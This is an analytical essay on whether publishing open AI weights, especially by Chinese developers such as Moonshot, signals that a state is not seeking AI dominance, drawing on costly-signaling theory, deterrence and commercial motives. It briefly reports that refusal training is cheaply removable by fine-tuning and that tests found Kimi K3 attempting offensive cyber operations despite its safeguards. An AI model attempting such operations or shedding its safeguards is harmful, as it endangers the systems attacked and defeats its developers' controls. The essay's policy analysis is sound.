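# Open-weight AI releases as a signal that a state is not monopolizing AI

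## Open weights, decisive advantage and credible restraint

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest of these models, while the leading American companies generally keep the weights of their best systems private. Because foreign governments can also download published models, publication bears on the old problem in international relations of how a state can convince others that it is not building up the means to dominate them.

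### What a developer publishes

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers on large amounts of text until the model predicts text well, and they store much of what it has learned. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* uses the example of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026 with a promise to post the weights ten days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more memory than a personal computer has, so more people could download the model than could run it. A government or a large hosting company could do both.

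Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without connecting to the publisher, who cannot watch the queries or cut off the user. They can test the model for as long as they like. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples to change what it is good at or how it behaves. The filters that a developer runs around a model in its own service stay on the developer's servers. The released model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo that training. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can contain such a model after its release.

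An open-weight release may omit the training data and the code and records that would let an outsider repeat the work. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that people often confuse open-weight models with open-source ones, which should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made them (how much is enough is disputed). No release includes compute, the chips and data centres needed to run a large model and, in far greater quantity, to train its successor. A rival state that downloads the weights therefore gets a finished model it can adapt, but not the means of making the next one.

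The usual alternative to publishing a model's weights is a closed model, which the developer offers through its own service, either free or paid. Many companies do both. OpenAI and Google, for example, offer open-weight families but reserve their most capable systems for controlled services. A developer can also withhold a model, offering the public neither the weights nor a service. Withheld models matter a great deal here because foreign governments can study open-weight models directly and try closed ones as customers, but can only guess at what a developer has not released. Patell and Guest think that ruling out hidden systems might require measures as invasive as tracking large amounts of compute across a whole country.

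### Decisive strategic advantage

Reassurance would be necessary if states feared that one of them could pull so far ahead in AI that nobody else could resist it. Patell and Guest define a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A state with better aircraft or a richer economy than its neighbours does not meet this very demanding standard, and neither does one whose rivals will catch up in five years.

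People who think AI could give a state a decisive advantage usually argue that because AI helps to build better AI, a small lead may grow into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, collects their statements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* popularized the argument, thought it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive, and expected the resulting military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), says advocates expect such a lead to bring offensive weapons and cyberattacks that others cannot stop, defences good enough to blunt a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

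Many analysts doubt that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage, mainly because of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for racing to build superhuman AI, argues that the AI would give such an advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. That ability rests on a secure second strike, meaning that enough weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could try to destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences that stop the retaliating missiles. The first would require finding every submarine and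 every truck-mounted missile at the same moment. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the plan would fail if the attacker missed even one, and the defender would be jamming sensors and laying decoys.

The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, argues that if an attacker had a near-perfect missile shield, the threatened state could still smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities. He concludes that even AI far beyond human ability would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state or to coerce it on matters it considers vital.

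The best reply to the sceptics is that a nuclear deterrent might change too slowly to keep up with an adversary whose science had sharply accelerated. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that the first American Columbia-class submarine formally entered construction in 2020 and is due for completion in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth, so that the leading state could build the forces for a disarming strike before a weaker one could build the countermeasures. Lalwani concedes that very fast progress could change the calculation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the defender would have time to respond, and the sceptics have the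 better case if it would.

### Fear and preventive action

Mueller's main point in Kreps and colleagues is that stability depends on what leaders believe about advanced AI, regardless of what it can actually do. If they expect a competitor to become far more powerful, they may prefer a conflict now to a worse position later. Mueller argues that this kind of strategic desperation led Japan to go to war in 1941.

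Preventive action is sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. Mueller lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines and researchers, and possible means, including missile strikes, cyberattacks, assassination and sabotage too subtle to notice. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states already have both the means and the motive to threaten one another's most destabilizing AI projects. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think states could manage it to keep the peace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is less hopeful about nuclear stability. It argues that as AI makes hidden warheads easier to find, each nuclear power worries about losing its arsenal, moves closer to hair-trigger alert and becomes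 more likely to mistake ambiguous events for the start of an attack.

Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the estimates and a group at RAND, the American research organisation, at the low end. Mueller himself suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, because China could then copy the results and put them to use faster. Wrecking those companies' laboratories would defeat that plan.

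A state that fears preventive action by a rival can harden its facilities against attack or threaten to retaliate. It can also try to reassure the rival that it does not intend to dominate or attack.

### Why promises do not reassure

A rival has little reason to trust a state that says it means no harm, because a state planning to dominate would say the same in order to be left alone while it grows stronger. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. When Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, listeners could not tell from his words alone whether China planned to dominate.

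An act carries information about a state's intentions if a state with other intentions would find it too costly. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a costly signal need not cost an honest sender anything, as long as it would cost a dishonest one. Suppose that being trusted is worth *b* to a state and that sending the signal costs it *c*. The signal separates the two kinds of state if *c* is smaller than *b* for the benign state and larger than *b* for the would-be dominator. If *c* is smaller than *b* for both, both will send the signal and the rival learns nothing. If *c* is larger than *b* for both, neither will send it.

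Costs also differ in when the sender incurs them and in whether the sender's later conduct changes them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) uses these two properties to distinguish four kinds of costly signal. International relations scholars had previously recognised only two, sunk costs and tied hands.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
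|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | No | Building a nuclear base in another country to show that one will defend it |
| Installment | In the future, once or repeatedly | No | Guarding, staffing and maintaining that base |
| Tying hands | In the future | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A leader's public vow, which voters will punish the leader for breaking |
| Reducible | At once | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Bomb shelters, which reduce a state's losses if it carries out its threat to fight |

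Real signals mix these types of cost. The base in the table involves both sunk and installment costs, and the installment costs can be larger over time. Quek puts the upkeep of one nuclear base in Europe at about US$260 million a year.

Quek also tested whether people respond to the four kinds differently. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a short scenario in which Country X threatens war unless Country Z leaves a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands, only the high cost made the threat more believable than no cost. Reducible costs made it more believable even when they were low. The participants were members of the public judging threats between imaginary countries, so the results should be applied cautiously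 to officials judging a rival's peaceful gestures, although Quek cites an earlier study in which an elite sample responded much as the public did.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the same four kinds of signal to AI. For instance, it counts public commitments to test models as tied hands, and continuing checks on how data centres use their chips as installment costs. It also warns that private companies lead much of AI development and may have different motives from their government, so a company's costly act is not necessarily a signal from that government.

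Publishing weights looks mostly like a sunk cost. The developer permanently gives up its exclusive hold on the model, however it or its government behaves afterwards. The release therefore doesn't bind anyone's future behavior. The developer can withhold its next model without losing anything more from the last release, except perhaps some reputation.

### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

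Scholars developed most of the theory of costly signals by studying threats, where a state wants to look determined. Yoder argues that looking harmless is systematically harder, and gives three reasons.

Shifting power makes it hard to judge a rising state's aims. While it is still weak, it has to behave well whatever they are, and a hostile state has an extra motive to do so, because revealing its aims early would provoke opposition when it is least able to withstand it. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating, but a patient adversary would have done the same. Threats do not have this problem, since a state willing to fight today will be more willing once it is stronger. Patell and Guest argue that a decisive advantage would make the problem of shifting power much worse, since what a state gives up now may look trivial beside what it could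 gain with that advantage.

Reassuring gestures, unlike threats, also tend to hurt the states that make them sincerely. A peaceful state that cuts its army is more exposed to every other state, including third parties, whereas a determined state loses nothing by publicly staking its reputation on a threat it means to carry out. Benign states therefore hold back from the strongest reassuring gestures, and other states can easily imitate the weaker ones they do make.

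The motive behind a state's gesture can also be unclear. China may seek control in the South China Sea for natural resources, regional military power, command of shipping routes or national pride, and only some of these motives threaten interests that the United States considers vital. A state with hostile aims has a strong reason to hide them. Open weights raise the same difficulty, because a company may publish a model to win customers or a government may have one published to calm its rivals, and the download is identical either way. Yoder concludes that reassurance is possible, but only under particular conditions.

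### Revealing intent and narrowing the gap

Besides signaling what the publisher wants, a release might calm a rival by changing what the rival has. These two effects need separate evidence.

An open-weight release could make a rival think a state is less likely to want dominance, because the rival reasons that a state seeking a monopoly would not have given the model away. That inference fails if such a state could have released the same model with little loss, or if the state had no say in the decision.

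If a release works by making a rival more capable, the publisher's motives don't matter. A rival that downloads and uses the model moves closer to the publisher's level, whether the publisher was generous, greedy, or hostile and miscalculated. How much the gap narrows depends on how good the published model is compared with the publisher's best, including models it withholds, and on whether the rival has the compute and skill to exploit it. Patell and Guest make a similar distinction. They define restraint as a state's decision not to threaten the survival of others even if it comes to hold AI that would let it do so easily, and they set aside deliberate efforts to preserve a balance of AI capabilities as a separate way of avoiding war.

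A release can signal restraint with little effect on the balance of power, or the reverse. If a government ordered the release of a model well behind its best, at a real commercial loss, rivals might give it some credit, but the balance of power would hardly change. If a company published a model close to the frontier to attract customers, while its government took no interest, rivals would learn almost nothing about that government's aims but would have a much better model than before.

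The effect of an open release also depends on how far a country is from the frontier. Kimi K3 scored below the strongest American closed model even on Moonshot's own benchmarks, so its weights could bring countries further behind considerably closer to the frontier while leaving the United States' position almost unchanged.

Narrowing the gap is risky even where it works. Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that sharing technology may ease a rival's suspicion but also tends to increase the rival's ability to attack. Anyone can download open weights, not just the rival a state wants to reassure, and Fearon, who is not worried about AI-enabled conquest, worries a good deal about AI that helps individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

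The question is whether the release of strong open-weight models is good evidence that the state behind them is not hoarding (keeping a capability from others to gain or hold a decisive strategic advantage). One position is that publication does reassure rivals, because it gives them what a monopolist would keep. Another is that developers publish for their own commercial or political benefit, so a release shows little about whether their state seeks to dominate. The third is that the harm from proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who could not otherwise have had them, outweighs any reassurance.

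## The case that publishing weights reassures rivals

Chinese officials have come closest to stating the reassuring view outright. Asked about the global AI race at a June 2026 press briefing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to the major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026). Six weeks later, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that no country should develop AI alone and called for "a symphony of international cooperation".

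Xi's concrete offers were more modest than that line. Over five years, China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and extend a Chinese AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. He urged the world to encourage open source but did not promise that Chinese companies would publish their strongest models, and he also spoke about keeping AI secure and under control. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, warns against treating the speech as a full endorsement of open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security.

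The day before Xi spoke, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States, which has the most reason to fear Chinese dominance, did not join. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise links the spread of Chinese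 AI abroad to Beijing's bid to lead in writing the rules. WAICO may well reassure countries that fear exclusion from AI, but it does little to reassure the United States.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), adopted by the 2025 World AI Conference, describes AI as an international public good and proposes cross-border open-source communities. But the open flow it proposes covers only "non-sensitive technology resources", and it suggests managing AI in tiers according to risk. Any model that could give a state a decisive advantage would surely count as sensitive, so a government could comply with the plan and still keep that model to itself.

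The American version of the argument is older and was mainly about companies. In his 2024 open letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". On China, he argued that keeping models closed would only handicap the United States and its allies, because Chinese spies could easily steal files small enough to fit on a thumb drive. He did not claim that publishing models would reassure China. Zuckerberg was still warning about concentrated control in August 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was by then releasing a small open model and arranging separate access for developers to a more powerful one.

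Publishing weights is a more credible signal than speeches and letters because it gives a rival the same tool the publisher has. The rival can examine it without trusting anyone's word, and the publisher cannot take it back or cut off the people who use it.

### The rival gets the same tool

Elon Musk said in 2015, when he was helping to found OpenAI, that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the remark in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) and explains that openness evens out some of the advantages one developer would otherwise have over another. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in compute and data.

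American companies use what Chinese ones publish. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years building businesses in China, gives an example in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society. Cursor, which makes coding software, said it had trained its own advanced model, Composer 2, but it had fine-tuned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Chinese laboratories also usually publish detailed technical papers with their major releases, so rivals learn some of the methods too. Graylin expects American models to incorporate most Chinese advances quickly, so that China's laboratories would in effect be doing development work for their American competitors.

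China's shortage of compute arguably makes its open-weight releases a stronger signal that it is not trying to monopolize AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of the United States' compute. If he is even roughly right, American companies could run a published Chinese model on a far larger scale than Chinese companies can, and a state seeking to dominate AI would be unlikely to give its rivals that advantage.

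Publishing the weights would be less strange if the model made little difference to the Americans. A senior engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models hardly affects China's security, because most people lack the hardware to run them on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models.

Smaller powers gain more from published weights. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) argues that only the United States and China can secure every layer of the AI industry, but that other countries can get AI good enough for their strategic needs without building frontier models. It calls the speed with which open models catch up "the great equalizer, for now". The weights are most useful to countries with decent data centres and no frontier laboratory, but the fears of such countries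 could rarely start a war between great powers.

### The publisher cannot take it back

Neither a state nor a company can recall model weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a state can leave a treaty and a company can change its terms of service. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as a reason for developers to weigh the risks before each release rather than commit to openness in advance. But because a release is permanent, it is also a more believable sign that a state is sharing AI. Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing set up more than a decade ago to finance development. Releasing money for a project is a complicated process, whereas countries that want Chinese models can already download them.

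Blocking one website does not undo a release. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, noted in The Wire China in June 2026 that Chinese companies' models account for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, even though China bans the site.

Although each release is permanent, a developer can still stop releasing new models. Bostrom saw that a developer might want to publish while AI was still fairly weak, when the information would spread anyway, and then stop as the critical stage approached. But keeping this option open gives up one of the main reasons for openness, the hope that it will prevent a monopoly. He writes, "If a policy of openness is reversible, it cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the fruits of advanced AI. China's policy looks reversible. Tan (2026), in *China wants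 the world to use its AI*, notes that even as Xi was urging cooperation, regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-weight ones.

Bostrom thought openness might become hard to reverse if it became a cultural norm, or if developers made promises they could not easily escape. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Loke give a more practical reason to expect it to last. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), they argue that Beijing is unlikely to withdraw its support for open releases soon, because projects around the world build on Chinese models and the releases earn China goodwill. A rival could reasonably base its plans on this forecast of China's interests for a year or two, but the forecast would not bind Beijing if a new model were worth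 far more kept secret.

### The rival can inspect it

Arms control usually stalls on verification, because a state may give away secrets if it admits inspectors but looks guilty if it refuses. Loke and Casper argue that open weights avoid much of this problem. Researchers anywhere can test a published model against an agreed standard, so the American and Chinese governments need "no blind trust or specialized infrastructure". They propose starting small, with a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice. If that went well, the group could write shared standards for high-risk open models, resolve misunderstandings, and prepare for agreed limits on dangerous capabilities in closed models as well.

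Both countries already do some of the testing. Loke and Casper report that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has examined DeepSeek's models for unsafe behavior, while a think tank close to the Chinese government has assessed 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. According to Webster, an American and British government analysis found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The testers did not have to rely on Kimi's developer, Moonshot, which had little incentive to publicize such a finding.

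Inspection has limits even for the published model. Stanford computer scientist James Landay warned in Scientific American that users who cannot fully examine a model's origins "might not know what's in there". Testers can record a model's answers to many questions, but they may miss behavior that only an unusual prompt brings out.

A bigger problem for a rival worried about hoarding is that inspecting a published model shows only what that model can do, not what other models its developer may have. Alibaba provided a mild example in 2026, when it offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service. A foreign laboratory that examined only the downloadable versions would have underestimated the company. It could have corrected the mistake by becoming a customer, but not if Alibaba had withheld the model entirely.

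Loke and Casper can accept this objection, because their proposal has a narrower purpose. Two governments that distrust each other could still use inspection to check each other's published models against a common standard, whatever else their companies were building. Inspection also shows a rival the minimum that the publisher can do. The technical papers that accompany many Chinese releases help a little more, since foreign engineers can use them to estimate what the same methods would yield with more compute. But the rival still can't tell how much more the publisher can do, because a secret model trained by a new method would leave no trace in the weights of an older one. Inspection is therefore weak evidence that a state is not hoarding, and a worried government would learn more by tracking compute, which Patell and Guest considered very invasive.

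### Nobody can cut off the users

The Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, as summarized by Cheung and Wang, make the last part of the case with China's own security in mind. They argue that a foreign closed model sends users' data abroad and is hard to oversee, and that its owner can end the service at any time. Buying from a domestic company keeps the data at home and makes oversight possible, but that company could also cut off the service. Only having the weights removes that risk. The same reasoning applies equally to foreigners who use Chinese models and worry about China.

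In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, on national security grounds. Tan reports that it later eased the limits on Fable, but that in July Mythos was still available only to selected American organizations. If Beijing issued a similar order, a bank in Jakarta that ran Kimi K3 on its own servers could keep using the model.

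This is probably the most solid of the four mechanisms, because it does not depend on the publisher's intentions or on what else it has built. A state that wanted to dominate others would benefit from being able to turn off their AI during a crisis, and publishing the weights removes that power over every copy already downloaded. Xinhua's August commentary *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) stresses this point. It accuses some American companies of trying to preserve monopolies and says that developers who build on Chinese weights are building their own houses, while others would have them rent.

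The protection against a sudden shutdown covers only the version a user already has. Models go out of date quickly, and someone who wants the next one depends on the developer to publish it too. Users may also come to rely on the chips and cloud services that work best with the model, so a country's dependence can grow every year despite this protection. Schaefer sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a chance for Beijing "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the whole set of technologies an AI product runs on.

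### From published weights to Beijing's aims

The mechanisms concern what a release does. Some people draw a further conclusion about what the releasing state wants, and in China's case their reasoning would run as follows:

1. A state racing for a decisive strategic advantage would keep its strongest models to itself.
2. Chinese companies publish the strongest models they have, or nearly so.
3. The Chinese government could stop them and does not.
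4. So the Chinese government is probably not racing for a decisive strategic advantage, at least not by way of these models.

Few analysts make this argument in full. Graylin comes closest. He associates arms races with secrecy and denial, and thinks China is mostly competing in a different way, by spreading AI through its economy and getting other countries to build on its models. But he also calls the open-source strategy "an emergent outcome of commercial competition, not a directed national strategy", which makes the releases much weaker evidence of the state's intentions. He adds that the state can still redirect companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, so a rival can infer something from its tolerance of the releases, though much less than from an order to publish.

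Webster supports the middle step of the argument but doesn't draw its conclusion. He writes that China "apparently shares its best with everyone", and is certain that the government could stop the releases if it wished. He infers only that officials did not consider publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. His caution seems right, because officials might have allowed the releases if they didn't want dominance, but also if they thought these models were too weak to provide it.

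Others reach the same conclusion from different evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that China is not currently racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. In The Wire China's account of their evidence, most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, its top leaders have not made it a national target, and there is no sign of a huge state project to build it. Government plans focus on getting businesses to adopt AI. Their article also cites open source as a sign of China's approach, but the argument depends little on it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, similarly finds that Chinese developers compete over efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, and talk less about AGI.

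Chan names two exceptions, Liang of DeepSeek and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. They run two of China's best-known publishers of open weights. A company whose leader is interested in AGI can therefore still publish its weights, and the claim that an ambitious actor would keep its models to itself needs more support than intuition.

A state may publish weights because it does not want a decisive advantage, or because it does not believe anyone is about to get one. Much of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence concerns the second reason. If China's leaders allow publication because their advisers think transformative AI is far off, a rival can take some comfort from that, but only until the advisers change their minds. A sceptical American official could accept every fact in the argument and still ask what Beijing would do with a model that it thought could give it a decisive advantage.

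### A closer race with less slack

In his paper, Bostrom tests the reassuring view by asking what else would happen if openness did make a monopoly less likely. He mainly used "openness" to mean promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Publishing weights alone transfers less, so his conclusions apply to it less strongly.

He expects openness to bring more developers close to the frontier by the time someone builds superintelligent AI. That makes it less likely that one of them will get far enough ahead to monopolize the benefits. But a lead also gives a developer time to make its AI safe. Suppose a developer needs six months after its AI is working to design and test safety controls. If it has a year's lead, it can do this and stay ahead, but if it has a three-month lead, it will finish three months behind and may lose its influence over what happens next to a less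 careful competitor.

The same problem arises if safety makes a system slower. A developer that is far ahead might accept a safe AI that runs at a hundredth of the speed of an unsafe one, at least for a while, but a developer in a close race could not. Having more competitors near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

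Openness can also help small groups. When every developer must make all the discoveries itself, large organizations have a big advantage. But if almost all the knowledge is public and only one insight is missing, a small team might supply it. If enough computing power is already available, that team could then move ahead very fast. Bostrom thinks openness would make capture by a small group more likely in that situation.

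Reassurance could restore some of the slack that a close race removes. Bostrom argues that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. But they have to believe that the winner will share, and a policy of open releases cannot guarantee this because it can be reversed. Today's releases might therefore tighten the race without giving rivals much confidence that releases will continue. Bostrom tentatively concludes that, from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, the effects of a closer race are negative overall.

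He is much more favorable to other kinds of openness. Developers could share their safety techniques and be open about their goals, plans and governance without handing over the technology. They could also hold stock in one another or set up joint research ventures, so that each would gain from the others' success. Openness about plans and unreleased capabilities would address a government's question about whether a rival is hoarding AI more directly than another release of weights would, but it would be much harder to check.

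## The case that publishing weights serves the publisher's own interests

A company that publishes a model to make money would do so whatever its government was planning, so a rival can learn little about that government's aims from the release. Many people who follow Chinese AI think commercial motives explain most of the country's open-weight releases. Others think the releases are a bid for influence, meant to make foreign countries depend on Chinese technology and adopt the standards that come with it. If they are right, the releases are evidence of an ambition that would do little to reassure rivals.

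Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, made the commercial argument bluntly in March 2024, when his company still kept its models closed. He told an interviewer that if he had a leading model, publishing it would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might publish theirs. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, quotes the remark. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 sixteen months after the interview.

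### Customers who would not use a Chinese service

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) made the same change. Li Zixuan, who manages products there, told the podcast ChinaTalk that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and reconsidered after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. The interview also appears as The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*.

DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of a hedge fund, had trained R1 to reason step by step before answering. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese open-weight models, that R1 wasn't the best model for every purpose, but it was free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. R1 startled investors so much that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the biggest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. Zhipu's managers concluded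 that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from its own service and from partnerships. As Li puts it, "you need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it".

Zhipu also had a problem with trust. Li says American customers won't accept a Chinese company's API, meaning paid access to a model on the company's servers, because they want their data to stay in the United States. If they have the weights, they can run the model on their own chips or rent it from an American host. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who took part in the interview, said he could not sign up for a Chinese API at work but did use several Chinese models in training his own. American attention also helps Zhipu in China, because Chinese technology journalists closely follow what American researchers and executives discuss.

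Publishing therefore cost Zhipu little in the American market, where it could not have sold its models anyway. In the notation used earlier for costly signals, *c* was close to zero and perhaps negative. A company in that position will publish whether or not anyone wants to reassure the United States.

R1 put pressure on other Chinese developers as well, because a middling closed model was hard to sell once customers could download a good one for free. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said his AI engineers cancelled their holidays and slept at the office until they had a competitive model. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Licences became looser too. Alibaba had restricted some of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 models to research, but it licensed its 2025 Qwen3 models for almost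 any use.

The publishers hope to earn the money back in different ways. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, so it can rent servers to people who run its free models. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of the growth in its AI business to developers renting servers for this purpose. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud of their own. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of public-sector clients, and Zhipu sells a coding subscription. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is not yet clear how lucrative any of this will be. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that investors value open-weight startups at far less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

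The people who run these companies also give reasons that have little to do with money. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Li mentioned helping academic research before he mentioned customers. They may well mean it, and a reputation for openness presumably also helps with recruiting. But these motives are no better evidence of Beijing's intentions than commercial ones are.

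### Outside help, scarce compute and domestic chips

A publisher may also benefit from other people's work on its model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, people had posted more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Chinese laboratories also build on one another's releases. DeepSeek, for instance, made smaller versions of R1 out of Qwen and Meta's Llama. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, compares this sharing to a study group and says that Chinese companies do it because they cannot win with closed models.

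Yang is more sceptical about how much the publisher learns. After Kimi K2 came out, he said that opening the weights does not improve the base model but can bring in customers, such as a legal startup that trains its own specialised agent on top of K2. If he is right, Moonshot must still pay to develop the next Kimi. It also learns from private users only if they publish their changes or report back. Chinese state media described one such case, in which local governments using DeepSeek's models kept in touch with the company's engineers about improvements.

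A shortage of compute is the most disputed motive. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, and Cheung and Wang argue that they partly make up for this by letting developers around the world work on their models. A stronger version of the argument is that Chinese companies publish because they lack the chips to serve users themselves. Training needs a fixed stock of chips for a few weeks or months, whereas serving the public takes more chips with every new customer. A company might therefore be able to train an excellent model but have to leave others to run it.

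Kotasthane and colleagues reject the stronger claim that chip scarcity is the main reason Chinese companies publish weights. They point to reports that Chinese cloud companies had more capacity for running models than they could use. They also argue that if the claim were true, companies with few chips would publish and those with many would charge for access, but Alibaba, which has the most chips in China, publishes the most models.

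Their second argument looks weaker if we consider only the best models. Alibaba has repeatedly kept its top Qwen model closed, and ByteDance, the well-resourced owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which have less compute, publish their flagships. A scarcity of compute would produce roughly this pattern, although small companies also have fewer customers of their own and so need publicity more.

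Outside hosts can help a publisher, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can therefore ask these hosts for a share of the income while they supply the chips.

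The last motive is to help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia, whose lead rests partly on CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Cheung and Wang explain that Huawei and others can adapt their products directly to a popular model if its weights are public. Liang told investors that domestic products were rapidly eroding the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia, though he said it took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

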